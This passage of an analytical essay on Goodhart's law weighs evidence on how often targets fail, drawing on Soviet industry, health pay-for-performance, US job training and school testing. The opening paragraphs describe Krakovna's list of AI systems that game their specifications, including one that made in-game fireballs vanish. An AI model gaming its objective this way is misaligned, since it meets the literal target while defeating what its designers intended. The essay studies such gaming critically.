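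In AI, the best-known collection is a list of examples of specification gaming kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, an AI system learned to play a video game inside its own simulation of the game, where monsters were supposed to shoot fireballs. The system found a way of moving that made the fireballs disappear as they formed.

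Krakovna's list had about 30 examples when she published it in 2018. She checks that each example is a clear case of gaming and not just a surprising or poor solution. A burst of attention to the list later brought in a number of new submissions from readers, according to the forum post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list's length therefore depends partly on how many people have heard of it, as well as on how often AI systems game their objectives.

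Krakovna's list of AI systems that gamed their objectives serves its purpose without including the systems that didn't. People who hear about one example often reply that the designers could simply close the loophole, and fifty different examples make that reply less convincing. But the list can't show what share of AI systems game their objectives, because nobody submits the ones that don't.

### How failures stay hidden

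Other biases make failed metrics less likely to be reported. Gaming that succeeds looks like good performance, so people may count a failed target as a success. Soviet industry provides some of the best evidence, because historians can now read records that officials once kept secret.

Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, studied Soviet managers who reported goods they had not produced. In July 1946 a secret decree ordered a crackdown, and between October 1946 and January 1947 the courts convicted 242 people and sentenced four of them to death. Harrison infers that much false reporting still went undetected. A false report usually needed several signatures, so the people who could expose it were often accomplices. Local party officials also looked good when factories met their plans. Superiors with proof of wrongdoing sometimes held it back as a means of control, and whistleblowers risked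 retaliation.

Soviet newspapers printed stories about dishonest managers, but censors allowed them only when they suited official policy, so the stories give little idea of how common such dishonesty was. An article from the Hoover Institution describes how authorities in Penza, in the late 1950s, told Moscow that an unfinished factory was complete and in production. They sent in output figures for it for more than a year while it was still unfinished.

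The cheating in the Penza case was unusually bold. Harrison describes undetected cheating as "pervasive but low-level", and earlier surveys of people who had left the Soviet Union similarly found that small exaggerations were common and large ones were dangerous. Nove argued that the growth figures would still be right if managers exaggerated by about the same proportion every year. For example, if output rises from 100 to 105 and managers always add 3%, they report 103 and then 108.15, which is still growth of 5%. Other scholars replied that managers probably cheated more when their plans were harder to meet. Either way, a large number of hidden failures may include few serious ones. Harrison's evidence also concerns only outright lies, so it would not include a factory that met its target by making heavy chandeliers and reported them honestly.

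Like Soviet managers, Chicago teachers who cheated on tests had something to hide. Jacob and Levitt had to infer the cheating from pupils' answer sheets, and their method still missed much of it. In a commentary on John and colleagues, Milind Watve, an independent researcher, argues that science rewards researchers for publications and grants even when they have made little progress on the problem they set out to solve. In his view, the worst result is that nobody recognises the failure. This is one critic's judgement, but a list of scandals would leave out failures of this kind.

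Organisations also advertise their successes, as NHS England did when its emergency departments had a record summer. The account of how Amazon improved its product-page targets comes from two of its former executives. A public agency has little reason to announce that a target achieved nothing, and a company may never reveal that such a target existed.

Academic research is also biased, but the direction of the bias is less clear. Braganza points out that journals are more likely to publish positive findings than negative ones. In research on targets, "the target reduced waiting times" and "staff manipulated the figures" are both positive findings. Studies that find neither a benefit nor gaming are the least likely to appear, so the published record could exaggerate both successes and failures. A government department that evaluates its own policy has a clearer motive to publish good news.

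Slow effects, whether good or bad, are also easy to miss. Braganza notes that people choosing between competitors now can't use results that will arrive years later. In Texas, the harm to weak pupils in some schools and the gains for weak pupils in others became visible in their earnings only when they were 25. Delay hides failures more than successes only if targets tend to produce quick gains and slow damage. Muller's complaint about short-term thinking suggests that they often do, but doesn't prove it.

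Concealment and selective reporting can largely cancel out. Suppose 30 of 100 targets fail and staff hide half of the failures, so outsiders see 15 failures and 85 apparent successes. If people are three times as likely to report a visible failure as an apparent success, failures will make up about 35% of reports, which is close to the true rate of 30% by luck. If staff hide 25 of the 30 failures, the share drops to about 14%.

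Krakovna's list and the tables of proxy failures are certainly biased towards failure, because they include only failures. The bias is also easy to see in how the cobra and rat stories spread. Soviet industry and Chicago's schools provide direct evidence that some failures were hidden. For targets in general, it is plausible but unproven that failures are over-reported, or that concealment makes the true failure rate higher than it looks.

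## How often do metrics fail in institutions?

Nobody has a list of all the targets that governments and firms have set, so nobody can say what share of them fail. Systematic reviews come closest to supplying this base rate, because reviewers search for every study that meets rules they fixed in advance. On the whole, the reviews report small average benefits or none, and little proof of harm, but these averages don't show how many targets failed. Studies of particular programmes add plenty of evidence of gaming.

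### What a base rate needs

Estimating how often targets fail requires a list of targets chosen without regard to their outcomes, a definition of failure, an observation period, and an estimate of what would have happened without each target.

The list of targets a researcher starts from affects the measured failure rate, because failed targets tend to disappear. Suppose a government sets 100 targets, 30 of them fail, and officials scrap 20 of the failures within five years. A researcher who starts from the targets still in force will find 10 failures among 80, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%. Starting from press reports could overstate the rate, since writers may prefer to cover failures. A safer list would be every target in the government's published plans for a given year.

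The definition of failure can change the answer just as much. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes accounting tricks that change nothing real, gaming that harms the organisation, and responses that do some good but less than the same effort would have done elsewhere. Counting all three as failures gives a far higher rate than counting only the harmful gaming.

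The, measured failure rate also depends on how long researchers follow the targets. If 5% of the targets still working fail each year, 5% will have failed after one year and about 40% after ten. Without a counterfactual, a researcher may also blame a job-placement target for poor results caused by a recession.

### Programmes, offices, people and records

The rate also depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose a waiting-time target covers 100 hospitals, each with ten clerks who keep equal numbers of records. In 20 of the hospitals, one clerk falsifies 5% of the records that clerk keeps. The rate of falsification is then 20% if the researcher counts hospitals, 2% if they count clerks, and 0.1% if they count records.

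| Unit counted | Share with gaming |
|---|---|
| Programmes | 100% (1 of 1) |
| Hospitals | 20% |
| Clerks | 2% |
| Records | 0.1% |

All four figures are correct, and a critic could cite one and a defender another. Jacob and Levitt's estimate of the cheating rate in Chicago also depended on whether they counted one test or a whole year's tests.

In a large programme, some gaming is almost certain. If 620 offices each have an independent 1% chance of gaming their targets, the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. Finding gaming somewhere in a national programme is therefore weak evidence that it is widespread.

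### The average public organisation

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Gerrish (2016), *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*, which combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found that performance management had a small positive effect on average. The effect was two to three times as large where organisations followed recommended practices, such as comparing their results with those of similar bodies.

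This is evidence against the view that targets usually make public services worse, but it is weaker than 2,188 independent estimates would be. The studies supplied an average of about 45 estimates each, and estimates from the same study tend to share its faults. Gaming can also inflate the apparent benefit when a study measures performance by the same figure that managers are trying to raise.

We could know the average effect of these systems exactly and still not know how often they fail. Suppose the true effects of different systems follow a normal distribution with an average of +0.1 on some scale of performance. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about 16% of systems do harm. If it is 0.3, about 37% do. Analysts can estimate this spread, but they have to separate real differences between systems from chance differences between studies, because even a system with no effect will produce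 a negative estimate about half the time.

Other reviews of public services also find modest benefits. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?*, by George and van der Wal, combined 48 estimates from 13 public administration studies and found a small positive effect that varied by outcome and region. PPIW's *Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, an evidence review for Wales, concluded that performance management can improve services and results for the people who use them, but found less hard evidence that it saves money. That conclusion could hold at almost any failure rate, so we can't infer from it how often performance management fails.

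### Paying for better health care

Pay-for-performance schemes give doctors or hospitals extra money for good results on chosen measures. Some measures concern the care given, such as whether a doctor has checked a diabetic patient's blood pressure, and others concern the patient's health.

Aaron Mendelson and colleagues reviewed 69 trials and observational studies of pay-for-performance in health care, of which 52 reported on processes of care and 38 on patient outcomes. The reviewers said in an interview for *Little Evidence Pay-For-Performance Improves Patient Outcomes* (2017) that some studies had linked the schemes to better processes, but that there was little conclusive evidence of better health. *Pay-for-Performance Programs Do Not Improve Health Outcomes* (Boggs, 2017) reported that the review found no consistent health gains in any setting. Doran, Maurer and Ryan (2017) also concluded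 that financial incentives in health care had generally not improved patient outcomes, and partly blamed poor design.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had published similar findings on primary care in 2011. Its review, led by Anthony Scott, included only seven studies. Six found modest improvements on some measures of quality, and one found no improvement. None of the seven addressed the possibility that better or keener doctors had chosen to join the schemes.

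A second Cochrane team, led by Gerd Flodgren, counted results from four earlier reviews. Payments for reaching a set level of care, or for changing its amount or quality, improved 17 of 20 reported outcomes. That 85% is a share of the outcomes that researchers chose to study and report, and several came from the same study, so it doesn't measure how often such payments succeed. The team found no evidence that financial incentives improved patients' health.

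A scheme that fails to improve health does not necessarily damage it. But a trial that finds no change in deaths, give or take 20%, could have missed a large harm, while a margin of 2% would rule one out. A scheme that changes nothing also costs money that could have paid for treatment, so it may be a net loss even if no patient suffers. Mendelson and colleagues called for more research on the downsides, burdens and costs of these schemes, and published a separate review of unintended consequences.

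According to RYOrtho (2017), researchers found the largest gains where performance had been poor, and advised organisations to use incentives there and stop once the improvement had lasted. Regression to the mean could explain part of those gains, as it did in the inflation studies. If it explains only a little, the finding supports Michael Barber's view that targets are best at improving very poor services.

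### Patients left out of the count

Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid family doctors for their scores on many quality indicators since 2004. One indicator might be the share of heart patients whose blood pressure is under control. Doctors can leave a patient out of the calculation, which is called exception reporting. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* lists some of the permitted reasons, such as a patient refusing treatment or already taking the highest dose they can tolerate.

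Without the rule, a practice could lose money by respecting a patient's refusal. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* adds that the framework might otherwise encourage doctors to select healthy, uncomplicated patients. But the rule also lets doctors hide patients they have failed to treat properly. If a practice has 100 heart patients and controls the blood pressure of 80, its score is 80%. If it excludes 6 of the other 20, its score rises to 80 out of 94, or 85%.

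The median exclusion rate was below 6% after the framework's first year. At 6%, a practice that really reached 80% of eligible patients could raise its reported rate by only about 5 percentage points, even if every exclusion was dishonest. Later, a typical practice excluded about 8% of eligible patients from the yearly dementia review, according to *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions*. Tim Doran and colleagues estimated in 2008 that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. Since many exclusions were presumably justified, improper ones probably cost less. Some practices may still have gamed the scheme heavily, because Doran's earlier work found that about 1% excluded more than 15% of their patients.

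*Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* points out that excluding a patient from a target may reflect either good care or gaming. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of reviews, reports that excluded patients were slightly more likely to be older, poorer or ill with several conditions, and more likely to die within a year. These deaths don't show that exclusion did harm, because a doctor has good reason to exclude a dying patient from a cholesterol target. But a doctor also has less financial reason to keep trying to treat a patient who has been excluded. The death rates therefore don't show whether good care or gaming is the more common reason for exclusion.

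The loss of accuracy is at least partly reversible, because practices record their exclusions. The dementia researchers put the excluded patients back into the calculation before comparing practices. Whether higher scores meant better health is less clear. *Do the UK government's new Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) scores adequately measure primary care performance?* found no sign that the care recorded in the scores would measurably change the population's health. But this early study used data from soon after the scheme began, and many of the treatments take years to prevent an illness.

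### Job training in the United States

The richest evidence on gaming comes from the programme that Courty and Marschke studied, which trained poor Americans under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. About 620 local centres ran it. The goal was to raise trainees' employment and earnings, and the gain for one trainee is

Δ = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is what the person earns after training and Y₀ is what the same person would have earned without it. Nobody can observe Y₀, so the Department of Labor set targets for Y₁, such as the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, report that 6% of the budget went on rewards for centres that did well and technical help for centres that fell short.

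Rewarding a training centre for Y₁, a person's earnings with training, can lead it to favour applicants who benefit less. Suppose one applicant would earn $15,000 without training and $16,000 with it, while another would earn $5,000 without it and $8,000 with it. The centre gets a better result by admitting the first, even though training would raise the second's earnings by three times as much.

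Centres found ways to improve their figures at both the start and the end of the programme. Some helped people look for work informally and enrolled them only after they had found a job, so those who found no job never counted in the figures. In interviews at 12 centres, 53% of people the centres had accepted but never enrolled said they had received some service.

Centres could also choose when to close a case. Under an earlier programme, some people had remained enrolled for two or three years after their last contact, so the department told centres to close a case after 90 days without any training services. Courty and Marschke (2003) report in *Making Government Accountable* that centres closed the cases of people with jobs at once and gave everyone else up to 90 days to find one. If centres had reported on the day training ended, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average,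 so a centre that reported 64% would have reported about 51%.

The extra people did have jobs on the day their cases closed, and waiting a few weeks for someone to find work is reasonable. The pattern at the end of the financial year is harder to defend. Centres just above their target held back the cases of unemployed trainees, while centres well above it or too far below to reach it closed such cases straight away, which kept them out of the next year's results.

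In 1990 the department began to judge centres by trainees' work and earnings in the three months after they left. Nine of the eleven administrators Courty and Marschke surveyed said staff then started to keep track of trainees during those months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on. All of the administrators said contact stopped after the third month. The help may have been useful, but its timing matched the period being measured.

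### Did the training targets do harm?

The centres that gamed most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke think that watching cases so closely took effort away from training, and Barnow and Smith call the apparent loss surprisingly large. But gaming was not randomly assigned, so bad management might explain both the gaming and the smaller gains.

An experiment at 16 of the centres gives better evidence on the measures themselves. Researchers randomly divided accepted applicants into those who could have training and those who had to wait 18 months. The difference in their later earnings shows the average effect of the programme. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, split the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, schooling and recent work. They checked whether the subgroups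 that scored well on the official measures also gained most from the programme. The measures did not predict the gains, and in some cases higher scores went with smaller gains. The 16 centres had volunteered, so the result may not apply exactly to the other 600.

Barnow and Smith summarise seven studies of this question, including an earlier one by the same team. Only one found that the measures tracked gains well, and it covered a programme that gave similar people the same training to become home health aides.

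The six failures out of seven don't necessarily support Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that get worse under pressure. One of the six studies followed people who had entered training between 1968 and 1970, before federal training programmes adopted performance management, and found no measure that worked consistently. Those measures were probably poor from the start rather than made worse by pressure.

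Courty and Marschke ran a before-and-after test on this same programme to check directly for a decline. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe the evidence of a decline as weak. They applied the test to American companies that had begun to pay executives according to Economic Value Added, roughly profit minus the cost of the capital used to earn it. At these companies, the measure's link with shareholder returns weakened relative to similar firms that did not adopt it. Sloof and van Praag conclude that executives could game the measure, but add that it may still be the best available.

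Critics also accused training centres of cream skimming, which means choosing applicants who would do well anyway. In Tennessee, 71% of trainees found jobs, compared with an estimated 62% if the centres had served a random selection of eligible people. Part of the gap arose because some eligible people never applied. In Corpus Christi, Texas, staff instead favoured applicants with poor prospects, apparently because they wanted to help them.

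Where cream skimming did happen, it seems to have cost little in total earnings. Assuming that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, Heckman and colleagues found that women above the bottom fifth gained about $800 over 18 months, almost regardless of rank, while the bottom fifth gained nothing. A centre that chose a woman from the upper half over one from just below it would therefore lose hardly any benefit. The choice could still be unfair to the second woman, since the law also directed centres to serve those most in need.

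None of this shows whether trainees would have done better without targets, because every centre had them. Barnow and Smith conclude that the standards did little to increase the programme's effect, but they found no American evidence on whether targets made staff work harder or more efficiently. If the targets did neither, gaming made them a net loss.

Dutch job-placement contracts moved gradually from partial to full payment by results, which let Koning and Heinrich (2013) compare weaker and stronger incentives. They found cream skimming and other gaming, but neither had much effect on outcomes. Full payment by results seems to have put more of the readily employable clients into jobs, though the jobs did not last longer.

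### Reviews that look only for side effects

*Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems* (Franco-Santos and Otley, 2018) reviews papers selected from work published between 1950 and 2017. Of these papers, 81% identified gaming as a major consequence of such systems, 74% mentioned manipulation of information, and 55% mentioned neglect of unmeasured work. These percentages are shares of the selected papers, so they don't show how often the systems fail.

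Franco-Santos and Otley included only papers that discussed harmful unintended consequences, so the 81% is a share of those papers. Some of them are theoretical or describe experiments with students, so they add no targets to the count. Franco-Santos and Otley explain in a footnote that the percentages reflect how much attention each consequence has received.

They also write that failures like the one at Mid Staffordshire are "not a rare occurrence", but support this only by citing other cases. Their search rules suited their aim of explaining why side effects happen. *Contemporary performance measurement systems* (Franco-Santos, Lucianetti and Bourne, 2012), a broader review, covered 76 empirical studies of how performance measurement affects behaviour, capabilities and results.

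### The evidence side by side

| Field | Gaming detected | Loss of accuracy | Effect on the goal | Evidence of net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public organisations, in Gerrish's meta-analysis | The average can't show it | The average can't show it | Small average gain | None on average, but some systems may do harm |
| Health-care payments, reviewed by Mendelson and colleagues | Left to a separate review | Not estimated | Some better processes, no consistent health gain | Not established; costs need more study |
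| British family doctors | Yes, but hard to tell from proper exclusions | Probably small at most practices | Early study found no measurable health gain | Not established |
| US job training, reviewed by Barnow and Smith | Yes, a great deal | Weak evidence; measures were poor already | Little or no added benefit | Gaming appears costly; overall effect unknown |
| Dutch job placement, studied by Koning and Heinrich | Yes | Not estimated | More placements, no longer-lasting jobs | Little effect of gaming on outcomes |
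| Executive pay, studied by Sloof and van Praag | Inferred from the data | Yes | Not estimated | Not tested |
| English hospital waits | Yes | Yes, modest where measured | Shorter waits | None on average; serious harm at one hospital |
| US school tests | Yes | Yes, though topic weights may explain part | Better maths, no clear gain in reading | Yes, for weak pupils at some Texas schools |
| Inflation targets | Little scope | None found | Clear benefit in 6 of 23 countries | Not established |

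The rows aren't a representative sample of targets. Researchers study large public programmes with good data far more often than sales targets at small firms, though most targets are probably more like the latter. Counting the rows wouldn't give a failure rate either, since one covers a single programme and another covers 49 studies.

### Can anyone give a figure?

The record doesn't support a single failure rate. For some kinds of failure it supports a rough range, but that range runs from the lowest to the highest result in particular cases, so it doesn't show the average.

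When the stakes are high and staff control the records, most programmes probably have some gaming. The share of offices or records involved ranges from fewer than 1% of English emergency records to a third of ambulance services.

The fake share of a measured gain varies just as widely. By one estimate, cheating explained at most a tenth of Chicago's rise in test scores, while score inflation may explain the whole rise in American state scores in 2013–15. Reports that "staff gamed the target" can describe either case, so they don't establish how much of a gain was fake.

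Few studies have compared a measure's accuracy before and after it became a target, so we can't give even a rough range for how often accuracy declines. Targets often fail to produce a detectable benefit, especially for patients' health, but many studies of these effects could have missed a small one.

The evidence on net harm is the thinnest. Texas provides good evidence that a target harmed particular people, but none of the reviews shows that the typical target in its field set back the goal it was meant to serve. This doesn't mean the rate of net harm is close to zero, because few studies tried to measure total harm and many had no comparison without the target. The findings in the table are consistent with 5% of institutional targets doing net harm, and also with 40%.

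A study that could settle the matter would begin with a public register of new targets, entered before anyone knew the results. Researchers would draw a random sample and state in advance what would count as gaming, loss of accuracy and harm for each target. Organisations would then adopt the targets in a random order, so that researchers could compare early adopters with those still waiting. Independent assessors would track the goal for perhaps ten years, using a measure that carried no rewards.

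To estimate a failure rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 380 targets. They would also have to correct for misclassified targets. Suppose 10% of targets do harm, and a statistical test detects 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 12.5% of all targets, and more than a third of those will be harmless. Researchers who know the test's error rates can work back to the true 10%, even though they can't tell which flagged targets are harmful.

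Cost is the main obstacle. The experiment at 16 training centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. Barnow and Smith suggest a cheaper method for job training, which is to routinely assign a modest fraction of applicants at random to basic services only. That would show the effect of each centre's training, but to learn the effect of the target, the government would also have to introduce it at some centres before others.

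## Has the law been made immune to counterexamples?

Even a well-run study of several hundred targets would settle little if believers in Goodhart's law could explain away every target that worked. They could say that the measure wasn't really a proxy, the rewards were too small, auditors kept everyone honest, or the failure is still to come. Any of these may be true in a given case, but if someone counts every failure as evidence for the law and explains away every success, no evidence can count against it. Philosophers call this immunization, which means protecting a claim by redefining its terms or adding an exception after a contrary case turns up.

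### Repairs and excuses

In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

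Adler could have explained any behaviour in the same way. A man who pushes a child into the water and a man who jumps in to save the child might both feel inferior, the first needing to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that evidence supports a theory only if the theory could have failed the test, and that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute it.

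Scientists don't have to abandon a theory at the first contrary result, though. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. According to the website Serious Science, they could work out the planet's position and mass, and the discovery of Neptune proved them right. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers tried the same repair by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. Both repairs were legitimate because each gave observers something specific to look for.

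Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, explained why scientists need this freedom. Every test of a theory also relies on other assumptions, such as how the telescope works and whether anything else has interfered. A bad result therefore shows that something is wrong, but not what. Lakatos called a repair progressive if it predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if it only accommodated known facts. *Popper vs Conventionalism* (Forrester, 2017) quotes a similar rule from Popper, that anyone who finds that a theory was rescued by such a repair must test it afresh.

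A defence of Goodhart's law can therefore be reasonable even if nobody thought of it until a target succeeded. But it must be a defence that someone could have stated before the outcome was known, and that others can use to predict how other targets will turn out. Each of the four common defences has an empty version and a testable one.

| Defence | Empty version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
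| The measure was not a proxy | Any target that worked must have measured the goal directly | Measures that people class as direct in advance stay accurate, and those they class as proxies don't |
| The pressure was too weak | Any target that worked must have carried low stakes | Accuracy falls once the reward passes a stated size |
| Safeguards held failure back | Something must have stopped people from gaming it | Accuracy falls if a named safeguard is missing |
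| Failure has not come yet | It will fail one day | A stated share of targets fail within a stated time |

### Was it a proxy?

Dan Davies gives a careful version of the first defence in *goodhart as epistemologist*. He starts by rejecting Strathern's sentence. A large organisation is too complicated for one manager to hold in their head, so managers need numbers, and some of those numbers have to trigger action. He asks people who favour affirmative action in university admissions but oppose quotas how they can claim to care if they never measure who gets in, or if they measure but do nothing about the result. If they do act on a bad result, he asks how that differs from a quota. Davies admits that the argument may not apply everywhere.

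Davies argues that Goodhart's law applies only when managers steer by a proxy for the state of a complex system that they can't observe directly. The money supply was such a proxy. A thermostat is not a counterexample, because it measures and controls the temperature, which is what its owner cares about. The same goes for the number of smallpox cases in a campaign to eliminate smallpox, and for the inflation rate at a central bank that wants low inflation. Davies says these targets have other problems, but not the one Goodhart described. He advises targeting what matters, even if something related would be much easier to measure. Like many supporters of testing, he blames "teaching to the test" on the test. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he adds that inputs and outputs aren't proxies for anything and can't be gamed.

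A commenter on the second post objected that people measure almost everything indirectly. A health ministry can't count smallpox infections, only the cases that doctors detect and report. Suppose 1,000 people catch smallpox one year and clinics detect 80% of them. The next year 1,200 people catch it, but the ministry has cut back on testing and clinics detect only half. The reported total falls from 800 to 600 even though more people caught the disease. A ministry could also frighten doctors out of reporting cases. The commenter also called the consumer price index an indirect and imperfect measure. Even a thermostat measures the air at only one spot, and an office worker who wants more heat can put a bag of ice on it.

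Another reader suggested that low inflation is itself a proxy for a good economy, and that the link may be breaking down because central banks now control inflation. A measure can be direct for one goal and a proxy for another, so Davies's defence is testable only if people name the goal before they see the result.

If they do, Davies's distinction predicts that targets for outcomes will stay accurate and that targets for proxies will fail. The record is mixed. Inflation figures seem to have stayed accurate, as he would expect. But ambulance response times are close to what patients care about, and a third of English services altered their recorded times. Davies could call that gaming, which he treats as a wider and more complicated problem than Goodhart's law, but then the law would no longer cover many of the cases that made it famous. An exam pass rate is plainly a proxy, yet pressure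 to raise it seems to have helped weak pupils at some Texas schools earn more as adults. Replying that the pass rate must have been a direct measure after all would make the law immune to counterexamples.

### Too weak, too well guarded or too soon

A participant in the forum discussion *Don't want Goodhart specify the variables more* gives a typical version of the second defence: things that look good to a person usually are good, but Goodhart's law applies when people start "optimizing really hard" for looks. This resembles the saying that anything is poisonous in a large enough dose, which doesn't help a doctor who needs to know the dose. A defender of Goodhart's law likewise has to say how large a bonus, or how strict a selection, is enough for the law to apply.

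For some measures, such as one with normally distributed errors, no amount of selection is enough to make them fail. Real targets have also survived strong pressure. Managers of English hospitals could lose their jobs over waiting times, and waits still fell. Anyone who thinks that pressure was too weak should say how much would have been enough. The best evidence for the defence that targets survive only under weak pressure comes from Chicago, where cheating rose after the city attached penalties to a test it was already using.

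The third defence, that safeguards prevented failure, is often correct. If price indices are reliable because independent offices compile them, they should become less reliable when a government ends that independence. Argentina provides a rough test. In 2007 its government took control of the office that compiles the price index, and for years afterwards official inflation was far below private estimates. Argentina had no formal inflation target at the time, but the government had a motive to keep the official figure low because that reduced what it owed on its index-linked debt.

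People who look for a safeguard only after a target has succeeded will always find one, because every organisation has some rules, auditors or honest staff. Organisations whose targets failed had them too, but a defender of Goodhart's Law can always say they weren't strong enough.

Nobody can refute the fourth defence, that every target fails eventually, because a target that has lasted thirty years might still fail next year. The claim becomes testable once somebody gives a rate of failure. New Zealand has had an inflation target since 1990. If its price index had a 10% risk of becoming unreliable each year, its chance of staying reliable for 36 years would be only about 2%. With a 5% yearly risk the chance would be about 16%, and with a 1% risk about 70%. One long success is therefore good evidence against a high yearly risk but not against a low one.

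A defender of Goodhart's law who can choose freely among all four defences can dismiss any success. If English hospital waits fell, the defender could argue that waiting time is an outcome and not a proxy, that managers faced too little pressure, that inspectors deterred cheating, or that the figures would have become unreliable if the ratings had lasted longer. Supporters of targets can likewise dismiss any failure by blaming a badly chosen measure.

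Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value. He believed that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that myths can develop into testable theories. Goodhart's law can likewise be a useful reminder to look for gaming, even in a form that no evidence could refute, but that reminder isn't evidence that a particular target will be gamed.

### Does every proxy come under pressure?

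John and colleagues have written the most developed recent defence of the idea that one mechanism lies behind all these cases. They describe a regulator that has a goal, and agents that the regulator rewards or selects according to a proxy. The regulator could be a government, a market or a female bird choosing a mate, so failure doesn't require anyone to cheat on purpose. They propose that a pressure towards failure arises under two conditions:

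- the proxy has consequences for the agents, so that incentives or selection push it up
- the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well.

John and colleagues use "failure" to mean only that the proxy diverges from the goal, not that it becomes useless. One of their examples is the Virginia opossum. A biologist watched 18 newborns reach a mother's pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues think the race lets the mother favour healthy young, but it also favours a weaker newborn that has grown strong forearms at the expense of the rest of its body.

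Complexity matters in their account because a regulator can't foresee every way of raising the proxy, and the ways that don't serve the goal often seem easier. They expect agents to find these "sooner or later", even by random trial. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the link between complexity and failure.

John and colleagues say that pressure doesn't guarantee failure. A proxy can stay reliable if it has a direct causal link to the goal, and a regulator may be able to tolerate some loss of accuracy. They expect failure to be more limited where the regulator itself is under pressure. A firm whose sales targets reward useless work may go bankrupt, while a public institution can carry on. In a commentary on the article, the ecologist Peter Nonacs gives an example of widespread cheating without collapse. Many harmless animals copy the warning colours of poisonous ones, yet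 these warning systems rarely break down, because a predator can be severely harmed if it ignores a true warning.

The theory's central claim is that a proxy diverges from its goal when nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure. On its own, this claim fits any outcome, because someone can always explain divergence by stronger pressure and a lack of divergence by stronger constraints. It becomes informative only if somebody measures the pressure and the constraints before the result is known. The remark about bankruptcy comes closest to a prediction, since it implies that measures should diverge less in firms with strong competitors than in monopolies or government departments.

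Several commentators disputed whether particular examples were failures. One example was that peahens prefer males with the biggest, brightest tails, which make males worse at escaping predators. The tail is a poor guide if a peahen's goal is healthy offspring, but Nonacs argued that her true goal, in evolutionary terms, is to have the most grandchildren. Sons with big tails attract more mates, so by that standard the proxy works well. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argued similarly that addiction is a failure for the person but a success for the brain's dopamine system.

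John and colleagues replied that failure is always relative to a chosen goal, and that there is always some goal for which there is no failure. They therefore reject the search for a single correct goal. Their view makes sense as a description of systems in which several parties want different things. For example, a Texas principal who moved weak pupils into special education may have got the rating they wanted, while the pupils lost out. But a researcher who chooses the goal after seeing the result can turn many failures into successes, or the reverse, so testing the theory requires writing the goal down first.

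The reply also drew a distinction that the original article lacked. Proxy failure is "open" when the proxy is a poor guide for reasons unrelated to optimisation, and "closed" when the proxy gets worse because people or processes optimise it. Suppose a teacher grades essays by length. The failure is open if long essays were never better than short ones, and closed if length was a fair guide until pupils learned the rule and began to pad their essays.

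John and colleagues think open and closed failures can need opposite remedies, because relying more on a proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. One commentator complained that quotas for women and minorities in positions of power don't end sexism or racism, partly because they leave out most of the people affected. John and colleagues replied that this is an open failure and a reason to apply quotas more widely.

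Under the definition Manheim and Garrabrant use, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the relationship between proxy and goal collapse. Only closed failure fits this definition. The American job-training measures that were poor from the start would be open failures. John and colleagues agreed to count both kinds as proxy failure because so many commentators had done so. Widening a definition makes confirming examples easier to find. This does little harm if researchers count the two kinds separately, which they can do by checking how well each proxy tracked its goal before it became a target.

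### How to test a tendency

A tendency can be real even when it has no visible effect. Gravity still pulls on a book resting on a table, and anyone can check by weighing the book or taking away the table. John and colleagues wonder whether proxy failure is like a natural law that "leaves its traces" even where no failure occurs. To show that, researchers would need a way to measure the tendency toward failure in cases where the proxy hasn't failed.

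For some targets, the pressure can be calculated from the rules. Mihnea Moldoveanu, a management scholar who also commented on the article, describes a salesperson who earns 10% commission on the first $1 million sold in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. Selling $1 million every quarter earns the salesperson $400,000 over the year, while booking all $4 million in one quarter earns $650,000. Anyone can therefore work out before the year begins that the reward for shifting the dates is $250,000. Under a flat 10% commission, the reward would be zero. The firm could also estimate the counterforce, which is the chance of catching the salesperson multiplied by the penalty. If sales bunched into one quarter just as much under the flat rate, the rising commission rates would not be the cause.

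Governments could test the effect of stakes in a similar way by giving many offices the same target and randomly assigning whether meeting it earns nothing, a small bonus or a large one. They would also track the goal with a second, unrewarded measure. If stakes create pressure, the gap between the two measures should grow most in the offices with the large bonus. If it grows equally everywhere, Campbell's law is wrong for offices of that kind. A rough version of this test in Chicago's schools supported the law, but Scotland's waiting lists are harder for it to explain, because they were misleading even though the penalties were mild.

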